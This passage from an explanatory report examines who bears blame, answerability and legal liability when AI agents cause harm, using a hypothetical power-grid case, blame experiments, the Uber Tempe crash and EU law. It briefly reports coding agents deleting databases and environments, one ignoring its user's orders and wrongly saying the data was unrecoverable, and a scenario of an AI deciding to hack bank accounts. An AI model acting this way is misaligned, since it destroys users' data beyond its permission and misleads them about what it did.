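In the power-line case, Kiener's test would probably include the operator, the engineers who trained the agent, the people who tested it, the designers of the display and the managers who installed it, though blame is much more limited.

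| What went wrong | Who deserves blame | Who owes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ignored a warning in the handover notes | The operator | All of them |
| The developer used an outdated limit it could easily have checked | The developer | All of them |
| Everyone took reasonable care, but a rare combination of loads defeated the agent | Nobody | All of them |

For the last row, Matthias can say that nobody deserves blame (a gap), and Kiener can say that many people owe customers an explanation (an abundance). Kiener's argument does not close the culpability gap, but it shows that having nobody to blame is a poor excuse for not explaining. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the wider debate to older disagreements about responsibility, including how important reactions such as resentment are to it.

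Holding many people responsible also creates a practical problem. If five people owe customers an answer, each can refer customers to the next. Kiener's list is also open-ended, because it depends on whom an investigator counts as a cause.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall unfairly on an operator who had little power to prevent a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

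Scapegoating can happen in the same accident as a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that people may want a scapegoat more when no one can legitimately be blamed for a harm. In the careful version of the power-line case, the operator is the easiest person to blame because the log records who clicked "accept" and when, while the decisions that shaped the agent were made over months of meetings at two companies.

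In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a related lesson from disasters such as the *Challenger* explosion. Accidents can happen even when no component has failed, and they argue that investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith on the information they had. They criticise approaches to AI safety that rely on operators and users to notice risks, because this can shift responsibility for safety onto end users or front-line developers. A junior engineer who trained the agent to a deadline and on data that others chose could therefore end up in the crumple zone too.

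If nearly all trained operators would have accepted the plan in the same 8 minutes, accepting it is weak evidence of carelessness. But a whole control room can share a bad habit, such as never reading the handover notes, so investigators also need to ask whether a careful operator could have made the missing check.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a philosophical account with two conditions. Both apply to the whole sociotechnical system, including its people and organisations, so a person's ability to press a button is not enough to meet them.

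The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for what the system does, and be able to fulfil that role.

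Suppose the second line in the power-line case supplies a hospital. Everyone agrees that this is a strong reason to avoid overloading the line, so investigators can test whether the system tracks that reason by replaying the case with and without the hospital. If the agent's reward treats all customers alike and the operator's screen doesn't show the hospital, the agent proposes the same plan and the operator accepts it both times. The system then fails to track the reason, even though a person approved the plan.

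Adding the hospital to the screen would help, because the operator could then reject the plan to protect the hospital. But if the system proposes only one plan, rejecting it means letting the first line disconnect, which might also endanger the hospital. The system would respond much better to this reason for rejecting the plan if the operator had a workable alternative.

Tracing gives a different result because someone other than the operator can satisfy it. A head of operations might understand the agent's weaknesses, have the authority to restrict its use, and accept responsibility for doing so. It would be fairer to question that person than an operator who knows the agent only through its recommendations. The condition fails if no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, as when the developer's engineers understand the agent but feel no responsibility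 for the grid, while the operator accepts responsibility but does not understand the agent.

An operator with 8 minutes and one proposal is therefore unlikely to satisfy the conditions alone. Methnani and colleagues describe tracing as requiring a person who is aware of the responsibility and accepts it. A signed job description could show acceptance, but it would not give the operator the understanding that tracing also requires.

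The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should respond to. The grid company may want lower costs while residents want fewer outages, and a system that responds perfectly to the company's reasons may ignore the residents'. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that applying the condition starts with identifying everyone involved and their reasons, but this does not settle whose reasons should prevail when they conflict.

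### Oversight before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that carry out long series of actions on their own. In its example, an AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approved every message, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but if she reviewed only general patterns, she would discover problems too late.

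They propose that she set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It has four kinds of content, shown here for a grid agent that acts without approval:

- Purposes: keep every line within its limit.
- Authorisation boundaries: never switch a line that supplies a hospital without permission.
- Considerations: do not keep exposing the same district to the risk of an outage.
- Escalation triggers: call the operator if the plan would load any line above 95% of its limit.

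She then inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. This can reveal problems that no single action shows. The secretary might have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it could turn away mostly students who need supervision. A grid agent's decisions could likewise each be defensible, yet all put the same rural district at risk.

Baum and colleagues combine this process with Kiener's strict answerability. If harm occurs despite a reasonable agenda, the person who set the agenda must explain the harm but does not deserve blame. Someone who set the agenda carelessly or neglected the inspections may deserve blame. If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the software's provider must answer. More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

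Baum and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can guard against a harm that nobody could foresee. They argue that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, even with no chance to prevent this particular instance. That earlier opportunity is a good reason to expect an explanation from the person but a much weaker reason to blame them, and Baum and colleagues distinguish the two.

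They acknowledge that an agenda could become "oversight theatre", in which a company produces documents and inspection records without changing what the agent does. They conclude that a company should delay using a high-risk agent if nobody can make it follow its agenda, or if nobody can check whether it did. Their account is philosophical, and they do not test it on a working system.

It also fits the power-line case only in part, because that agent proposes one action at a time and waits for approval. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who sets the agenda, and say it needs more work before it covers institutions or shared oversight. In a grid company, managers, operators and safety staff would probably all contribute to the agenda, and the account does not yet establish which of them would have to answer for it.

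## Whom do people and institutions blame?

People may blame an operator who does not deserve it, while a company that deserves some blame may avoid it. After the power-line outage, the operator might see his or her own part in it quite differently from how colleagues, customers, prosecutors and the companies involved see it. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge themselves and others after an accident involving AI. The evidence on prosecutors and companies comes from a few real cases, so it is harder to generalise from.

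### Feeling responsible with fewer choices

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. Thirty seconds into each one, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled the person to take over. When the video ended, the person had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

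A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The correct action was always available except in the last flight, where every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and rated the AI system and its developer in the same way.

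People with only one action available chose correctly more often in the first nine flights, because that action was always the right one. They also decided faster. But they felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, and they were less inclined to think that they had caused it or could have foreseen it. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with four or six. In this experiment, the software improved accuracy only when it left people a single action, and cutting the choice from six actions to two made no measurable improvement.

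Much like the group with one action, the operator in the power-line case has a single plan to accept or reject and no alternative ready. A second workable plan on the screen might make operators feel more responsible for their choices. But feeling responsible is poor evidence of control, because the people with several actions felt responsible for a crash that none of those actions could have prevented. A company could exploit this feeling by adding a useless option to the screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy the EU's AI Act.

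The paper is inconsistent about how people judged the AI. According to its abstract, judgements of the AI and the developer did not differ between the groups. The detailed results support this for the developer, but for the AI they show a statistically significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. The paper does not state which of these two groups held the AI more responsible.

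The difference in judgements of the AI is small in any case. The researchers used a test whose statistic, H, grows as the groups' answers move further apart. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranked answers that the number of actions accounts for. This share is about 36% (98.87 / 273) for participants' own responsibility and about 4% (11.35 / 273) for the AI's. The main finding therefore stands, but the abstract should have reported a small change in judgements of the AI.

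Faas and colleagues also conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because they held it about as responsible as its developer. The questionnaire cannot really establish this, because someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may only mean that it caused the crash, as a burst tyre might. The statement about participants' own responsibility is ambiguous in the same way. Participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk.

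### Blame in a team with an AI

Colleagues and customers usually judge accidents they took no part in. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people divide responsibility between two members of a team when nobody knows which of them made the mistake. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal audit then found that the team had made a mistake. In some versions the employee was the reader, and in others the employee was someone else.

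Readers divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on the employee.

| Study and mistake | Whose team | Employee's score with an AI | Employee's score with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Reader's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Someone else's | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 13 or 14 |
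| 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Reader's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Reader's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10 |

In every version, readers held the employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually try to shift blame elsewhere. The seriousness of the mistake had no significant effect. The difference in Study 2 could be 13 or 14 points because the paper gives two figures for one of the averages.

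Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. They argue that people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so they expect the human to question or override it. In Study 2, readers considered the employee more independent than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that the AI added, on average, to the responsibility they assigned to the employee. The later studies found no evidence for two other explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and that people think it lacks a mind.

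The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect. Readers assigned responsibility first and rated autonomy afterwards, so some may have chosen their autonomy ratings to fit their earlier answers. A stronger test would vary the AI's freedom to act and measure whether the division of responsibility changed.

All four studies used imagined scenarios about bank loans. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The result appeared in every version, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect may be much smaller in a real investigation. The loan scenarios gave no clue about who was at fault, whereas an investigator of the power-line outage would have logs, test results and witnesses.

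The scale also left out the bank and the company that built the AI. Readers could only divide responsibility between an employee and the software, so those who thought bad design had caused the problem could not blame the developer.

### When the human and the AI swap roles

In experiments that Carro and David Lagnado published in March 2026, participants read about a human and an AI that together caused financial losses by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the result. They rated the human and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame both heavily or blame neither.

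Blame depended on who chose the harmful method. People blamed the AI more when a user asked it to make money and it decided to hack accounts, but they blamed the user more when the user ordered the hacking. Letting the AI also choose the goal of making money had little further effect.

The researchers then swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and the human doing the hacking. These are the average blame ratings out of 100:

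| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

In every role, a human received more blame than an AI that did the same thing. For example, a human who obeyed an order to hack got 87 points, while an AI that did so got 47. The researchers suggest that people see a human as free to refuse. However, they recruited different participants for the experiments with the original and swapped roles, and the second group was about seven years older on average, so some of the difference in blame could come from the samples.

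Participants blamed the user less when the story included a developer, but they blamed the AI about as much. In one version, the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which might have been expected to attract more blame. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored its safety test results or never run the tests.

Describing the AI in more detail also reduced blame for the user. When the AI was described as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Similarly, readers of an accident report may blame the power-line operator more if it refers only to "the operator and the agent" than if it separately describes the grid model, the training, the display and the decision to install them.

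None of these stories closely matches the power-line case. In the closest one, the AI orders a human to hack a bank and the human obeys. Anyone can see that hacking a bank is wrong, but a bad switching action may look entirely reasonable.

### Why the experiments give different answers

The drone and bank experiments compared different things, although the drone experiment seems to show that AI makes people feel less responsible and the bank experiments that it makes them feel more responsible. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues varied how many choices a person had and always included an AI. In the bank experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues varied whether the other team member was an AI or a human and didn't tell readers who had made which choice.

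The participants' tasks also differed. In the drone experiment, they had just made ten decisions and seen a crash, and they rated their own responsibility on a separate scale. In the bank experiments, they had played no part in the events, and any responsibility they did not assign to the AI had to go to the employee.

An invented example shows how much the scale matters. Suppose an observer rates an operator's responsibility for an accident at 60 out of 100 whether the operator's partner is a human or an AI, and rates the human partner at 60 and the AI at 40. If the observer has to divide 100 points between operator and partner in proportion to these ratings, the operator gets 50 points with the human partner and 60 with the AI. The operator's share is 10 points higher with the AI, about the same increase as in the bank studies, although the observer considers the operator equally responsible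 in both cases.

The results are compatible. An operator with one available action may feel only slightly responsible, while colleagues who must choose between the operator and a machine blame the operator. A similar gap appeared in Study 4 of the bank experiments, where readers assigned about 8 points more to an employee called Jo who worked with an AI than to themselves in the same position, even though the facts were the same. At the Israeli dairy, the control-room operator was also more lenient than the other staff about the spoiled milk.

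Earlier research is just as mixed. Carro reviews studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the human less than the system. In healthcare, people judged the two similarly, and in a farming scenario they blamed a robot less than a human who made the same decision. A grid company therefore cannot assume that the public will blame its operator more than its software, or the reverse.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

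On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel as a human on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself and her job was to watch and intervene if needed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. The following times come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

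| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, but took her for a vehicle and later for an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a crash was imminent, and its design left the response to Vasquez |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer |

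The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also found serious faults at Uber. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. It had removed the second employee from the car, which gave the remaining one more to do, and it rarely used recordings to check whether its drivers were paying attention. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had no effective measures against it. It attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, and also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight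 of testing as contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking available. These changes suggest that Uber had practical alternatives before the crash.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in September 2020 Vasquez alone was charged with negligent homicide. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

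In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because leaving her without a second employee made a crash only a matter of time.

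The two sides also disagreed about how Vasquez was using her phones. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If they were right, her job may have contributed to the distraction. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to settle this or weigh her conduct against Uber's.

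Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) quotes the county attorney's statement after the plea that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle". In the terms used earlier, this describes her role, but not how much of the death was her fault or whether Uber had given her a job that people can do reliably.

Kroll and colleagues consider Vasquez an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The example fits only partly, because the NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The stronger criticism is that the criminal case held one person accountable for a failure that several company decisions had contributed to.

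The power-line operator has a better defence than Vasquez because the operator spent the available 8 minutes on the decision. But unlike Vasquez, who did not approve any action, the operator approved the one that led to the outage.

According to NHPR, California prosecutors also charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after the partly automated car killed two people while on Autopilot. Civil courts can divide fault among more parties, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025.

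### How companies explain damage by their AI tools

Companies often give the first public explanation of a failure, and they may have a commercial interest in emphasising one cause over another. One example is a dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, had reported that engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

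Amazon disputed this explanation. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Gizmodo quotes the company as saying the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action.

Amazon may be right that the permissions were too broad, but the tool could also have been a cause. If the newspaper's version is accurate, either narrower permissions or a less destructive choice by the tool would have prevented the deletion, so both the permissions and the tool's choice pass the but-for test. A person could have made the same mistake, but in the newspaper's version the tool made it.

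The term "user error" also does not specify whose error it was. Amazon did not publicly blame a named engineer, and any engineer involved may have been following the company's normal practice. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, describes at least two outages involving AI tools. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS required a second person's review only after the outages. If so, managers as well as users had decided how much the tools could do unchecked.

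Replit responded differently when its AI coding agent deleted a database belonging to the technology investor Jason Lemkin in July 2025. Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored his orders. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced new safeguards, which treated the deletion as a problem with the product. The agent wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", but this generated text did not compensate Lemkin or show that anyone had accepted responsibility. The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later restored it.

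A customer may in turn blame its suppliers. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of a firm called PocketOS, and the system of its cloud provider, Railway, erased the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway and the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Crane also had a stake in who was blamed, since his firm had chosen to use these products.

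All of these agents took actions rather than just recommending them, so developers could not point to an operator who had accepted bad advice. In the AWS case, Amazon was both developer and deployer, and it pointed to the people who had set the tool's permissions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide which actions it may take. This shifts the blame from the person who approves an action to the person who decides that no approval is needed.

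Outsiders have little evidence for checking such explanations. In Tempe, an independent agency examined the car's data and video and published its findings, but the main public accounts of the AWS outage are a statement from the company that makes the tool and a newspaper report based on unnamed sources.

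## Who is legally liable?

A court has to decide who pays for the power-line outage, even if philosophers leave open whether anyone deserves blame for it. If a customer's claim fails, the customer bears the loss. The operator, the grid company and the developer can each be liable on different grounds, some of which do not depend on blame. The details vary between countries, and some of the most important rules in the European Union are about to change.

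### The operator's negligence

Negligence is the most general ground for liability. A claimant usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

In the power-line case, a court would compare the operator with a competent colleague who had the same screen and the same 8 minutes. The outage itself proves very little, because a careful decision can turn out badly. If the operator ignored a warning in the handover notes, the claimant would have strong evidence of negligence. Evidence that most trained operators miss this kind of error would help the defence.

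A claim can fail because of the type of loss, even if the operator was careless. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1973 English Court of Appeal case, contractors had negligently cut the cable that supplied a steel factory. The factory recovered the damage to the metal in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches that it would have melted if the power had stayed on. English law calls the loss on those four batches "pure economic loss", because it does not follow from damage to the claimant's body or property. French law allows such claims more readily, but in England much of what 20,000 customers lose in an outage would be unrecoverable for this reason.

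### The employer's liability

Operators seldom pay compensation themselves. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The employer may then try to recover the money from the employee, but German labour courts limit how much. Employees usually owe nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence, but can owe the full amount for gross negligence or intentional harm.

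An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee did something wrong. The grid company is not vicariously liable for the agent's mistakes, because the law does not treat software as an employee. If the operator made every reasonable check, the claimant therefore has to show that the company itself was negligent, for instance because managers installed the agent without a display of predicted loads.

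Many grid companies also have special protection against claims for outages. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a grocery chain sued New York City's electricity company over food and business lost in the blackout of July 1977. The company's terms of service made it liable only for gross negligence. The jury found gross negligence, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict. The evidence included a control-room operator's failure to disconnect some customers in time to save the rest of the system, although dispatchers at the state's power pool had urged him to. Gross negligence is much harder to prove in the power-line case, because that operator followed the advice given, even though it was bad.

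### The developer and the new Product Liability Directive

Households have no contract with the developer, and outsiders would struggle to prove that its engineers trained the agent carelessly. In the EU, they can instead bring a claim under product liability law. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires claimants to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

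The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May 2026, so the new rules also cover a product released on 9 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied on its own.

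The new directive settles this point by naming software as a product. The explanatory recitals in an earlier print of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer whether the software runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud. A grid company that trains an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer, as is a company that substantially modifies someone else's agent outside the developer's control and then puts it into service.

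The directive does not cover non-commercial open-source software, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. For example, if the developer built a free grid simulator into the agent, it could not pass a household's claim on to the volunteers who wrote the simulator.

Electricity is also a product. In *Cafpi v Enedis* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old directive that a distribution company is a producer if it changes the voltage of electricity before supplying it to customers. A surge that burns out a household's television could therefore make the grid company liable as a producer. A blackout fits this rule less well because no electricity reaches the customer.

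#### When is an agent defective?

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

Under the recitals of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias concluded that manufacturers are not morally responsible for such behaviour, but the directive puts the legal risk on the firm that chose to sell an unpredictable machine.

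The recitals also make it hard to blame an inattentive user. Foreseeable use includes understandable misuse, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A developer that knows about automation bias would therefore struggle to argue that it expected operators to catch every error.

Even so, one bad recommendation may not make an agent defective, and the directive does not specify an acceptable error rate. Suppose the agent gives good recommendations 95% of the time and the best human planners manage 90%. A developer could argue that the agent is safer than the public can expect, and that any planner sometimes has failures like this outage. A claimant could reply that the relevant question is whether the agent was safe in this situation. This reply is much stronger if the agent had an outdated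 limit for the second line, because the claimant can then identify a specific flaw.

A developer might also argue that a recommendation is only information, which the new directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case, the Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. But the recitals expressly count AI systems as products, and here the alleged defect is in the software that calculated the plan. The claimant seems to have the better argument, though courts have yet to apply the directive to an AI that gives advice.

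#### Changes after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it released the product. The European Union removed this defence for defects caused by software, updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or consents to a change, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the developer's automatic update at 2 a.m. made the agent worse, the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

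The developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The recitals to the European Union's law make an exception when the manufacturer supplied the update but the owner never installed it. A grid company that freezes its agent so that operators can learn the agent's limits may therefore take on some of the risk if it refuses a safety update.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the developer's own knowledge. If a rare combination of loads caused the agent to fail, the developer would have to show more than that its own tests missed it. A court might decide that more simulations could have found it. Member states may exclude this defence for some products, so the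 result can differ across the EU.

#### Access to evidence

Customers cannot inspect the agent's training data or reward. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court can require this evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand, if it considers this proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may attend a hearing.

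The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

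A further presumption could matter most for learned agents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Union mentions machine learning in the recitals as a source of such complexity, and adds that claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

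The directive regulates disclosure between claimant and defendant, but not disclosure by third parties. A household that sues only the developer may have to rely on national law to obtain the grid company's logs, which could show what the operator saw.

### Does the operator's acceptance protect the developer?

Under Article 13 of the European Union's directive, when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. In a household's claim against the developer, the operator and the grid company are third parties. The rule therefore largely defeats the developer's most obvious argument, that nothing would have happened if the operator had rejected the plan.

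Suppose a household loses property worth €1,000, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the grid company 40%. The household can claim the full €1,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover €400 from the grid company if national law allows it. But if the developer is bankrupt, the household may have to sue the grid company for negligence and prove that someone there was careless.

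Article 13 applies only if the agent was defective and the defect contributed to the outage. An operator who approved a plan despite a clear and accurate warning that it would overload the second line might be the only legal cause. National courts will have to decide where joint causation ends. The recitals' example is a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product, which is different from a trained employee whose job is to judge the product's advice. But the article covers any third party's act or omission and makes no exception for professional users.

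The rule changes if the injured person was also at fault. If the switching caused an electrical fault that injured both the operator and a neighbour, a court could reduce the operator's compensation because of the operator's carelessness, but not the neighbour's.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The following table applies these limits to the outage, assuming that a defect in the agent caused each loss.

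| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A home ventilator stops and its user suffers an injury | Yes | Personal injury |
| Food spoils in a household's freezer | Probably | Damage to private property |
| A surge ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes | The exclusion is only for property used exclusively for work |
| Work files on that laptop become corrupted | No | The freelancer uses the data professionally |
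| A self-employed baker's dough spoils | No | The property is exclusively professional |
| An employee loses a day's pay because a factory closes | No | Pure economic loss |
| The factory's own machines break | No | The factory is a company |

An insurer that has compensated a household can take over the household's claim, so the developer may face a few large insurers instead of thousands of customers. Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to claim normally expires ten years after the product's release.

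The directive leaves other legal routes open, so a factory can still sue in negligence or under a contract, though the limits on economic loss and on grid companies' liability may apply. In many outages, the businesses the directive excludes will probably lose more than the households it protects.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims mainly to prevent harm and gives people harmed by AI no general right to compensation. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the developers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

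Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents (European Commission, *Article 26*). Staff who oversee the system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

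Both articles would be relevant to the power-line case. If the developer's software cannot show the load on the second line, operators may be unable to interpret the recommendation properly, which is a problem under Article 14. If the grid company gives operators the authority to reject a plan but no help in finding another one, it may have failed to provide the support that Article 26 requires. Neither article imposes duties on the operator as an employee. The Act's fines for these breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, apply to providers and deployers.

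Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of human oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can intervene, so Article 14 will be harder to apply to an agent that carries out thousands of small actions on its own.

#### Postponed dates

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

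High-risk systems already in use before that date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company that installs its agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying, while a competitor that installs the same agent a month later would have to comply immediately.

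In a power grid, only AI systems that are safety components count as high-risk. The Omnibus treats any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, so a developer cannot avoid the rules just by calling an overload-prevention agent an optimiser.

Once the rules apply, they may also help people who sue for compensation. If the agent lacks the oversight functions that Article 14 requires, a court could treat this as a breach of a mandatory safety rule and presume under the Product Liability Directive that the agent was defective. If the grid company breaches its duties as a deployer under Article 26, a claimant could use the breach as evidence of negligence, though it would not make the agent defective.

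### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI. In some cases, courts would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore remain under national law, without the directive's rules on disclosure and causation.

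The withdrawal probably makes little difference in the power-line case. The proposal's recitals excluded damage caused by a person's own assessment and action when the AI had only given advice. The Commission reasoned that causation was then no harder to prove than without AI, because the claimant could trace the damage to a human decision. This overlooks how difficult it can be to establish why the operator received bad advice. If the agent had carried out the switching itself, however, the proposal could have helped claimants a great deal.

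### Regulators and criminal courts

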